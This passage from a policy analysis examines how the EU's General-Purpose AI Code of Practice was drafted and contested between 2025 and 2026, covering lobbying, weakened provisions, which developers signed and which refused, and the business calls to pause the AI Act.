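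The Commission did not reply to the groups before they published. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that in June they complained about the consultants to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. They said the Commission had still not responded to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Commission had said at the outset that it was holding separate workshops for providers because they were the ones who would have to apply the code. That is a fair reason to consult them in detail, but it does not explain why the other participants should not receive the minutes.

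Unequal access is easy to establish, since the Commission itself announced the workshops, but its effect on the text is harder to prove. The groups' best evidence is that Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for the assessment of one risk to be made optional, and the third draft made it optional. But those words come from papers addressed to governments, so the companies may have succeeded through a channel other than the workshops, and the chairs may have had their own reasons for the change. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the groups that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all.

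The speed of the drafting probably disadvantaged small organisations as much as the workshops did. Many of them had only one or two people to follow the entire process, while a large company could give each draft to lawyers and engineers who worked on little else. Participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that even some who praised the process as inclusive saw its pace and the technical knowledge it required as barriers.

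The last months of drafting are the most troubling. On 30 June 2025, with the final text nearly ready, the opinion article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the late text. The Commission may dispute this account. If it is accurate, the companies could still press for changes when nobody else could see what was changing.

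Providers also had an advantage that did not depend on how the drafting was organised, because they could refuse to sign. A civil society participant told the two campaign groups that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke". The Commission could in principle have responded to a refusal by imposing common rules, but it showed little willingness to do so in early 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised at that time, after criticism from Google and Meta, that the code would not create "any extra burden".

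### The companies' opposite complaint

The companies thought they had too little influence. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber the developers, but the number of participants is a poor measure of influence because the developers had their own meetings with the drafters.

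Their complaint that the code went further than the Act deserves more attention. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and papers from Google and Microsoft also described requirements that "go beyond the scope of the AI Act". The US mission to the EU made a similar case in April. Some of the code's requirements, such as the use of outside evaluators, have no counterpart in the Act's text. But a code that only repeated Article 55 would have been useless to the companies, which needed to know what the regulator would accept. Members of the European Parliament, meanwhile, accused the drafters of narrowing the law, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

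The companies pushed harder on copyright than on safety, according to a member of an AI governance non-profit, who told the campaign groups that the resistance to external evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

### Approval and the Signatory Taskforce

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that when the final text came out on 10 July 2025, it was still uncertain whether the Commission and the member states would endorse it. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* records that the Commission and the AI Board then approved it.

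On 2 February 2026 the AI Office announced a Signatory Taskforce to help companies apply the code consistently, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2026). The AI Office chairs the taskforce, and signatories can choose to join. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reported that most had joined.

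Companies thus have a standing forum where they can discuss the code's meaning with the regulator, and civil society groups are not members. But regular contact with signatories does not have to soften the rules. The AI Office used its July 2026 meeting with them to restrict the "marginal risk" clauses.

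## Objections that the drafts were being weakened

Complaints about the code intensified after the third draft came out on 11 March 2025. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, and the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested within about three weeks, and a coalition of civil society groups did so at around the same time. They accused the drafters of dilution, which means removing a duty between drafts, making it optional or widening its exceptions. Article 55 of the Act is so vague that a weak code could weaken the law itself. The French Senate warned in an opinion that unambitious implementing documents for the Act would weaken the European rules as a whole.

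Digital-rights groups thought the code was too narrow because it would let companies ignore discrimination or images of sexual abuse. Safety researchers worried more about how well companies would test for the listed risks and who would check the results.

### The list of compulsory risks

The first draft, from November 2024, named six types of systemic risk. *EU AI Act in Action*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists them as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation, and "large-scale illegal discrimination". DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* notes that the draft left room for others, such as risks to public health.

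Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported that the drafters introduced the disputed hierarchy of risks, which was absent from the December draft, in the third draft. Under the third draft, companies would commit to "selecting and further characterising" the risks that were "significant enough to warrant further assessment". One appendix listed the risks that every company had to select. A second list, of risks for "potential consideration", included child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and risks to fundamental rights.

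Eight people signed the negotiators' letter to Commissioner Virkkunen. Seven had represented the European Parliament in the talks on the AI Act: Brando Benifei, who led for the Parliament, and Axel Voss, Deirdre Clune, Petar Vitanov, Svenja Hahn, Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky, who followed the law for their political groups. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had led the talks for the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. The letter is undated. Bertuzzi reported on 25 March that they had sent it that day. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates it to the end of the previous week and counts seven members of the European Parliament as signatories. That count omits Artigas and includes Clune and Vitanov, who had already left the Parliament.

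*Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) quotes the negotiators' complaint that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary", which they said was "never the intention" of the agreement. According to the newspaper de Volkskrant, as reported in *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (Dutch News, 2025), the companies behind ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek would no longer have to test for racist or discriminatory content, and their systems could come under political pressure to take more extreme positions or help with interference in foreign elections.

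The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT), the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights were among sixteen organisations and individuals who then signed CDT's joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The signatories feared that model providers would choose risks from a list instead of investigating what their models could do. European firms that build on the models would then have to assess the remaining risks themselves, and might struggle to get the information they needed because a provider could say it had never selected the risk in question.

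The letter's signatories also answered the reasons given for the change. One reason was that the compulsory risks matched the safety frameworks many companies already used, which would make compliance easy. The signatories replied that only one of those frameworks made a meaningful attempt to cover human rights and child abuse material. Another reason was that harms to rights arise in particular products, so other laws deal with them better. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the drafters as naming the AI Act's rules for AI systems, the EU's data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. The signatories replied that these risks depend partly on how a developer trains the model, before anyone builds a product with it.

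The remaining reason, which is central to the dispute, was legal. The drafters relied on the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Their critics relied on another part of the same definition, which names fundamental rights among the things such a risk can harm. The negotiators thought the drafters had confused the question of which models are powerful enough for the stricter rules with the question of which risks the providers of those models must then assess.

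The drafters had the stronger argument on discrimination. A tool that screens job applicants can be just as biased if it runs on an old and fairly weak model, so the harm is hardly specific to the most advanced ones. The civil society letter cites an international scientific report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which describes biased outputs and non-consensual intimate images as well-established harms. That shows the harms are real, but it also supports the drafters' reading if much weaker models already cause them. The critics were right, however, that the whole category should not be optional. A very capable model might, for instance, make it easy to piece together the private lives of millions of people from scattered data, and a company should at least have to check for that risk.

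The final text comes close to this position. Companies must look for risks to fundamental rights, but must fully assess only those that meet the legal definition of a systemic risk. That is more than the March draft required and less than the November draft, which named discrimination. The final text addresses the concern about elections more fully, since harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Benifei told IAPP that the Parliament's side had secured important provisions on fundamental rights.

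### The withdrawal of Reporters Without Borders

Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process on 2 April 2025. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* reports that it left because of the technology industry's "overwhelming influence" and the lack of safeguards for the right to information. The organisation was particularly concerned about deepfakes and mass disinformation. According to De La Feld, its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said that the code lacked "a single concrete provision" against the dangers AI poses to access to reliable information.

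The organisation probably lost little by leaving, because ordinary participants could hardly speak in the meetings. But it also didn't get what it wanted, because the final rules on manipulation concern attempts to distort what people believe. Careless errors in a chatbot's news reports would rarely count, although they also affect access to reliable information.

Other rights groups stayed. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, wrote that the third draft "weakens crucial safeguards to no clear purpose". WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* was much more positive about the July text, calling it a significant step towards protecting fundamental rights, but still criticised the closed-door process with industry.

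### External evaluation before release

Companies, by contrast, objected that the rules on external testing were too strict. The second draft expected them to give external evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering help and computing power, and largely unrestricted access to the model. Companies said this went far beyond existing practice, in which a developer gives a few chosen assessors access under strict security conditions. They also argued that the AI Act allows either internal or external testing, so the code should make external testing voluntary.

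The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* did not go that far. Signatories would obtain "independent external systemic risk assessments" before release, unless the model "can be deemed sufficiently safe". After release, they would enable outsiders to carry out exploratory assessments.

On 25 June 2025, with the final text nearly ready, more than 40 signatories wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. They included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* summarises their three demands:

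- External testing should be mandatory for models with systemic risk, because a company in a hurry to launch is a poor judge of its own safeguards.
- The code should have a regular review process and a faster one for amendments in an emergency.
- The AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people and the office as a whole to 200. In April, De La Feld had put the office at about 140.

The signatories wanted these things because the largest developers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing" (quoted in CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*). They still defended the code as proportionate, arguing that most of its duties would fall on only 5 to 15 companies and resembled what the industry already did. Catelijne Muller of the Dutch organisation ALLAI signed what appears to be the same letter, which ALLAI's *Open Letter* (2025) describes as a response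 to a last push by lobbyists to water down or derail the code.

It is unclear whether the letter included the complaint that the March draft made the assessment of fundamental rights optional. CADE attributes this complaint to the whole coalition, while CAIDP presents it as its own. CAIDP signed the letter, so its account is probably more reliable. If it is correct, the scientists may have made no request about the list of risks.

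The July text still requires external evaluation, except for "similarly safe or safer" models and for companies that can find no qualified evaluators. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* quotes Markus Anderljung, one of the drafters, as saying that outsiders must test a model that might "pose greater risk than models already on the EU market". That covers most new frontier models, where the scientists most wanted external evaluation, but the exceptions make the requirement narrower than the blanket one they had asked for.

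The final text only partly addresses another of the rights groups' objections. Outside evaluators examine the risks that the company has identified, so a company that concludes its model poses no systemic risk to fundamental rights need not hire anyone to test that conclusion before release.

### Publication of safety documents

On 17 February 2025, before the third draft, Benifei told a parliamentary committee that he had "serious concerns" about how much companies would reveal about their training data and whether firms further down the supply chain could get the information, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. CAIDP complained that the third draft required a provider to disclose only its "contact details" to the public. Similarly, under the final transparency chapter, companies publish an address for requests and are only encouraged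 to consider publishing more.

The dispute over publishing the safety documents began later and moved faster. In March the drafters proposed that companies publish information on systemic risks "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation". This meant publishing summaries of the Framework and of each Model Report, with sensitive passages omitted. On 3 July participants learned at an online closing meeting that the provisions on public transparency would be removed because they had no legal basis in the AI Act.

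Ten organisations and academics objected the next day in an open letter, which the European Writers' Council reprinted in *Code of Practice* (2025). The signatories included SaferAI, the French AI safety centre CeSIA, The Future Society and Pour Demain. They wrote that people who never agreed to be exposed to a severe risk should be able to learn of it, find mistakes in the company's assessment and prepare defences. They argued that publication would mean little extra work for companies, which had to write the documents for the AI Office anyway. They were prepared to accept a weaker rule requiring companies to release the documents only on request.

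Some of their legal arguments were weak. For example, they cited Article 95 of the Act, which concerns voluntary codes of conduct, not codes of practice. Their best argument rested on Article 56, under which a code of practice should cover the measures for assessing and managing systemic risk. Publication is one of those measures if outsiders can find a flaw that both the company and the AI Office missed.

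The text of 10 July still contained a duty to publish, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. It is unclear whether the letter changed anyone's mind in six days or whether the presentation on 3 July had exaggerated the cut. The condition fits the Article 56 argument well, and the March draft had a similar one. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), the exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" was new. A developer that releases a cheaper and weaker version of its flagship may therefore publish nothing about it.

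Five members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, protested after publication. IAPP reports that they accused the Commission of letting public transparency provisions be removed at the last minute and rules on assessing and mitigating risk be weakened. They also asked why it had not consulted the Parliament on such changes when most providers had reportedly seen the full text. The complaint about procedure is stronger, because a late cut is hard to contest even if it is small.

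### Where the critics' demands competed

The two groups of critics agreed about publication, which helps researchers check a test for biological weapons as much as it helps them check for bias. Six of the ten signatories of the July letter had also signed the civil society letter in March. The other four included SaferAI and CeSIA, which work on the dangers of advanced AI.

Their interests diverged on the list of risks. Every compulsory risk needs its own scenarios, tests and, for most new frontier models, outside evaluators, which takes money, skilled people and the attention of a small AI Office. If the drafters had added discrimination, privacy and abuse images to the list, companies would probably have spent less on testing for loss of control or tested for every risk more superficially. Staff at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, had the opposite priority. In Hugging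 Face's *EU AI Act*, they objected to the selected risks, as they had in the first round, and wanted companies to concentrate on "more immediate concerns" rather than predict the technology years ahead.

The legal interpretations of systemic risk also differed. The scientists could call the code proportionate partly because it applied to so few companies. The narrow reading, which ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities, supports that limited scope. The rights groups and the negotiators also wanted a model's reach to count. On their reading, a provider would have to examine ordinary harms that become serious because so many people use the product.

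Both groups also faced the problem that companies could refuse to sign. The civil society letter says the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Any new duty might drive a company away, so a concession to one group of critics made the next one harder to obtain. There is no sign that safety researchers deliberately traded fundamental rights for better tests, and CAIDP campaigned for both. But on the choice of risks, safety researchers got most of what they wanted in the March draft while rights groups got very little, which helps to explain why the rights groups protested first.

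### What changed between March and July

| Subject | Third draft | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental-rights risks | Optional to consider | Compulsory to look for; full assessment only if systemic | Stronger |
| External evaluation before release | Required unless "sufficiently safe" | Required unless "similarly safe or safer" or no qualified evaluator is available | Largely kept |
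| Published summaries | Where necessary | Where necessary, with an exemption for similarly safe models | Weaker |
| Staff who inform the AI Office | Separate commitment not to retaliate | Part of a measure on risk culture | Moved and weaker |
| Protection against theft | At least the RAND SL3 level | A goal the company sets, above a minimum | Weaker |
| Technical records | Kept until 12 months after the model's retirement | Kept for at least 10 years after release | Stronger |
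| Incident records | Kept for 3 years | Kept for at least 5 years | Stronger |

The whistleblower rule shows how "moving" a provision can weaken it. Under the March draft, companies would have promised not to retaliate against any worker who told the AI Office about systemic risks, and to remind staff every year of the office's mailbox for such reports, if the office set one up. In the final July text, the absence of retaliation is one of several signs of a healthy risk culture. An employee fired for reporting a risk could therefore no longer point to a broken promise, and could only argue that the company's culture is unhealthy.

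The change on security is smaller than it first appears. SL3 is a level of protection that the research organisation RAND described in 2024, meant to withstand well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Freshfields points out that the final text mentions it only as an optional reference. Companies must still plan for capable criminal groups and insiders, so the minimum is similar in substance, but auditors no longer have an outside benchmark to measure companies against. The March commitment also mentioned achieving the higher levels, SL4 and SL5, while the final text lets companies decide whether to do so.

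The longer record-keeping periods are an improvement. If a company sells a model for three years and then retires it, the March rule would have let it discard the technical records after the fourth year. It must now keep them for ten years. The drafters also made the copyright chapter stricter by replacing several promises of "best efforts" or "reasonable efforts" with firm commitments. According to IAPP, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, complained in a press release that the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse.

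Whether the code was weakened therefore depends on the provision and on which earlier draft is the starting point. The code no longer names discrimination as a risk, as the November draft did, and it lacks the performance indicators that the drafters had planned then. It does restore some of the coverage of fundamental rights that was missing from the March draft. Most of the weakened provisions would have helped people outside a company judge its conduct, through a published summary, a recognised security benchmark or whistleblower protections. External evaluation is the main exception. The duties that were strengthened mostly concern the records a company keeps for the AI Office.

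CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, judged that the final safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". This is compatible with the critics' objections, because CSET was comparing the chapter with what companies already did, while the critics were comparing the text with its earlier versions and with the law. Benifei seems to have held both views. He signed the protest about late removals, and CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* records that the parliamentary working group he co-chaired urged every provider to sign the code. He told IAPP that the companies had obtained "important concessions" and so had "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

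## Which developers signed and which refused

Most of the leading Western developers signed the final code, but Meta refused, and the well-known Chinese developers did not sign. The European Commission's first list, published on 1 August 2025, had about 26 companies (Kroet, 2025). On 9 September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole code, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

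| Group | Signatories on 9 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| US developers at or near the frontier | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI (one chapter) |
| European developers | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Pleias |
| Others | AI Studio Delta, Bria AI, Cohere, IBM, Open Hippo, ServiceNow, WRITER |

The number of signatories is a poor measure of the code's reach. In April 2026 the European Commission still listed 28 full signatories. By 1 August, the day before enforcement began, the list had lost eight little-known signatories, such as Lawise and Humane Technology, but no large developers, and it had gained AI Studio Delta. The Commission gives no reason on its page for the removals. The eight may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have decided that they did not develop general-purpose models.

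A company can also sign the Safety and Security chapter without having a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that such a company should specify which of its models it will apply the chapter to. Only the signatures of the six US developers, and perhaps Mistral's, therefore matter much for frontier safety.

### Why the signatories signed

About a week before Meta refused, OpenAI announced that it would sign the code. Google and Anthropic had not yet taken a position. According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, OpenAI saw the code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in the region. This reason is mainly commercial, since a company that wants to sell to European businesses and governments benefits from telling them that it follows a code the regulator accepts.

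Anthropic followed on 21 July 2025, giving reasons that had more to do with safety. It said that the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which it had long supported, and that safety standards had to stay flexible as the technology changed. It also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Signing probably meant less new work for Anthropic than for a company starting from nothing, because a developer that already has such a policy has less to add when it writes a Safety and Security Framework.

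Microsoft was more cautious. In a July 2025 interview with Reuters, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, its president, Brad Smith, said the company would "likely" sign but needed to read the documents first. He also welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry.

Google signed the code despite having reservations about it. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote on 30 July 2025 that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He was concerned about departures from existing EU copyright law, steps that would delay approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets. These reservations have no legal effect. A company can leave out a whole chapter, but Google accepted all of them, including the one on copyright.

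xAI did use that option. On 31 July 2025 it said that it supported AI safety and would sign the chapter on it, but it called other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. It must therefore find other ways to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. This is a surprising choice if one assumes that companies mainly dislike safety rules, because the Safety and Security chapter is by far the most demanding of the three. It fits what a participant in the drafting told the campaign groups, that companies had fought much harder over copyright than over external evaluation.

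The French developer Mistral signed the code and also joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act, a request the Commission declined. These positions are compatible, because a company can want the duties delayed and still want the easiest way to meet them if they arrive on time. Mistral was also less free to refuse than an American competitor, since Europe is its home market. Its signature is therefore weak evidence that it thought the rules were good.

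### Meta's two arguments

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign. Kroet (2025) quotes his view that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and his two objections to the code. He said that it created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not say which measures he meant, but a comparison with the Act shows where he might have a case:

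| Requirement in the code | Closest provision in the Act | Does the code go further? |
|---|---|---|
| First incident report within 2 to 15 days | Article 55: report "without undue delay" | No, it puts figures on the duty |
| Protection against criminal groups and insiders | Article 55: adequate cybersecurity | No, it explains what is adequate |
| External evaluators for most new frontier models | Article 55: evaluate the model, with no rule on who does it | Yes, it removes a choice |
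| Free access for independent evaluators after release | Article 55: assess and mitigate systemic risks | Probably |
| Published summaries of safety documents, where necessary | None in Article 55; Article 56 covers measures for managing risk | Yes, to a limited extent |

Kaplan was right that some measures have no direct counterpart in Article 55, though "far beyond" is an exaggeration for most of the chapter. It is less clear why this should be a legal problem. Article 56 requires codes to cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so they may cover more. A voluntary code can't add legal duties, so Meta can still argue that its own staff can test a model well enough to satisfy Article 55.

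Meta's argument is stronger when applied to how the AI Office uses the code afterwards. The Commission suggests that companies that haven't signed carry out a "gap analysis" comparing their own measures with the code's. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, saw the same approach in the AI Office's first formal requests for information in August 2026. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects companies either to have signed or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If officials treat every gap as a failure, measures that go beyond the Act become nearly compulsory for all providers. Meta could fairly complain about that, but refusing to sign does nothing to prevent it.

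The argument about legal uncertainty is weaker, because most of the uncertainty comes from Article 55 itself, which binds Meta whether or not it signs. A company without the code has to guess what "state-of-the-art" evaluation means and then persuade the regulator that it guessed correctly. The code does contain vague words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable", and following it does not create a presumption of conformity. Its meaning can also change after a company signs, as it did when the AI Office restricted the "marginal risk" clauses a year after publication, and the office will review the whole code at least every two years. But signatories can decline to sign an updated version, and they can leave at any time.

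Meta does avoid one kind of uncertainty by not signing. Officials can compare a signatory's conduct line by line with its specific written promises, and a company that expects to fall short of some of them may reasonably prefer to argue about a short, general article of law. Meta could have signed only the chapters it accepted, as xAI did. Since it signed none, its objection was either very broad or partly political. Kaplan was criticizing the EU's policy as much as the drafting when he complained that the code would hold back AI in Europe.

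### What a refusal costs

A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties as a signatory but has more work to prove that it meets them. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law. The Commission also warns that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models throughout each model's life, because officials know less about what it is doing. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code.

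Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Smaller fines would be consistent with the Act, which makes commitments under a code a factor in setting the fine.

Until enforcement began in August 2026, refusing to sign brought Meta little more than bad publicity. A company with a large legal department can also handle the extra paperwork much more easily than a start-up, which would have to devise its own method of compliance and defend it with a handful of staff. Refusing is therefore least burdensome, relative to their means, for the companies whose signatures the Commission most wanted. The burden would grow if the AI Office used its new powers to demand access to a non-signatory's models, or imposed a larger fine because the company had no commitments to point to.

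### Meta after the refusal

Meta does not seem to have reversed its refusal to sign. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) listed it as a non-signatory on 30 July 2026, and it was absent from the Commission's list of signatories in September.

Meta refused to sign the general-purpose AI code in 2025, but in July 2026 it agreed to follow the EU's separate code of practice on labelling AI-generated content. Help Net Security reports that the labelling code's first list of signatories had over 180 organisations. Markus Reinisch, Meta's head of public policy for Europe, presented the decision as a continuation of labelling work the company began in February 2024, and promised to work with the AI Office to keep the approach practical (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). Meta is evidently willing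 to sign a code under the AI Act when the commitments suit it.

Meta's refusal has become more important because its models have improved. It released the first model in its Muse Spark series in April 2026 without publishing the weights, the parameters needed to run it. Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September. In *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and better at coding than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin notes that such comparisons are hard to check. But if Wang is even roughly right, Muse Spark 1.3 is very likely a model with systemic risk, and Article 55 applies to it once Meta places it on the EU market.

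Publishing the weights would not free Meta from these duties, because the Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open with open weights but kept a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). If people in the EU can download Muse Spark Open, Meta has probably placed it on the market there. Meta would then owe the AI Office a full safety assessment if the model counts as having systemic risk, and only the basic documents if it does not.

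Meta has been slower to bring Muse, its personal agent, to Europe. Muse runs on Muse Spark and can shop, book travel and manage email. Meta launched it in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Centrum.cz's *Pošlu ti svůj svět, pokud mi pošleš tvůj*, a Czech report from October, said that the agent was not yet officially available in Europe. Meta then brought it to the UK, which is outside the EU, according to RTTNews' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK* (2026).

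An agent that reads people's messages raises problems under data protection law, and companies often launch in English-speaking countries first, so the AI Act may not be the reason for this order. The agent's absence from the EU also doesn't show whether Meta offers the underlying model there through another product.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other prominent Chinese developers, such as Moonshot AI and ByteDance, do not appear on any of the Commission's lists from April, August and September 2026. Unlike Meta, they do not seem to have publicly explained their absence, so it is hard to tell whether they object to the code, see no benefit in it or expect nobody to pursue them.

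The Act applies to Chinese developers if they place a model on the EU market. Commissioner Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to Chinese companies, among others, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. One set of requests concerned safety and went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, while another concerned copyright and training data. She did not say which set the Chinese companies received. Only the safety requests would suggest that the AI Office regards a Chinese model as having systemic risk.

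A Chinese developer that trains its models with relatively little compute may stay below the threshold for systemic risk. It could then offer Europeans a fairly powerful open-weight model with very few obligations to the AI Office, unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk anyway.

Enforcement is also harder against a company with no staff or assets in the EU. The AI Office can question and eventually fine such a company, but may struggle to collect the money. It could order the company to withdraw a model from the market, but it can't retrieve copies already downloaded. The Commission has far more ways to put pressure on Meta, which has offices, advertisers and hundreds of millions of users in Europe. The absence of Chinese developers from the list of signatories is therefore probably harder to fix than Meta's.

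### How much a signature is worth

The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes signing as a signal of a company's "intent to adhere". The signal is weak because the law gives almost every developer a reason to sign. Careful companies sign because they already do much of what the code requires. Signing also brings more predictable supervision, an initial period of leniency and the option of leaving later, without changing a company's legal duties, so careless companies may sign too.

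A calculation with invented numbers shows how little one might learn. Suppose that 90% of careful developers would sign, and 70% of careless ones. Someone who starts out thinking that a given developer is as likely to be careful as careless should, after it signs, put the probability that it is careful at

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%.

If the developer refuses, the figure becomes

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%.

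On these assumptions, a refusal is considerably more informative than a signature. But the numbers could easily be wrong for Meta, because a company may refuse for political reasons that have little to do with how carefully it tests its models.

The US administration made this point more harshly, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, Bertuzzi reported. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused and kept releasing models. But the Commission did deliberately make the alternative to signing less attractive, so signing does not amount to endorsing the rules.

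Signatures are more useful as a tool for the regulator than as evidence of a company's attitude. An official who thinks a signatory rushed its tests can ask why external evaluators had eight business days when the code gives 20 as appropriate for most risks, and by signing, the company has already accepted that this is a fair question. Without the code, the official would have to argue about what Article 55 means.

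The signatures also affect the companies that did not sign. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all hire external evaluators, Meta will find it harder to argue that doing so is unreasonable or impossible. This depends on the signatories keeping their promises and the AI Office holding the other companies to a similar standard. The EU did better than it might have at binding the leading developers to the rules, since six of the main US developers accepted the safety chapter and Meta's refusal in July 2025 did not lead many others to refuse.

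## Calls by companies and governments to pause the AI Act

While AI developers were deciding whether to sign the code, other companies and several governments were asking the EU to postpone the AI Act, the law behind the code. Some wanted to delay only the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software used in recruitment, health care or critical infrastructure. Others also wanted to delay the duties on general-purpose models, which would have left the code's Safety and Security chapter without legal backing until 2027. News reports tended to describe both requests as a pause of "the AI Act".

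### The turn towards competitiveness

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former European Central Bank president and Italian prime minister, published a report on making Europe's economy more competitive. According to Board Agenda's *Draghi calls for a pause on EU AI Act* (2025), he named the AI Act among the laws that created regulatory uncertainty and risked excluding European companies from innovation. The Commission followed in January 2025 with a plan called the Competitiveness Compass. In March, national leaders called for cutting the cost of administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized companies. The US government was also pressing the EU to regulate less.

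The first AI proposal the Commission gave up was the AI Liability Directive, a draft law separate from the AI Act that covered when people harmed by AI could claim damages. The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the directive. Members of the European Parliament protested, according to Heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The directive had never become law, so frontier developers had no duties under it, but its withdrawal removed a possible second reason for them to be careful. The Commission can fine a provider under the AI Act, but the fine doesn't compensate anyone the model has harmed.

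### The letter of 3 July 2025

On 3 July 2025, a month before the duties on general-purpose models were due to begin, a group of European business leaders sent the Commission a letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop". The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst and launched at the Paris AI summit that February, organised the letter. News reports put the number of signatories at between 44 and 50. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* listed 50 in July 2025, and the initiative's own copy of the letter later carried 58 names.

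The signatories asked for a delay to the duties on general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and those on high-risk systems, due in August 2026. A few signatories, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, developed general-purpose models, but most of the others were companies like Airbus, Lufthansa, Carrefour and BNP Paribas, which mainly use AI or build it into their products. The delay would also postpone Article 53's requirement that model developers give such companies the information they need for their own compliance, a drawback the letter does not mention.

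The signatories accepted that AI needs regulation. They wanted the two years for "reasonable implementation by companies" and for "further simplification of the new rules". These aims conflict, because companies can't prepare for rules that lawmakers are still rewriting.

The July letter followed other appeals. Heise reports that in 2023 more than 150 managers asked lawmakers to reconsider the AI Act before adopting it. Three days before the July letter, nearly 30 founders and investors published another call for a pause, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025).

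### Testing the case for a pause

The argument of the July letter needs four premises:

1. The standards and guidance that companies need are late.
2. The rules are unclear and overlap with other EU laws.
3. Companies therefore cannot comply by the deadlines.
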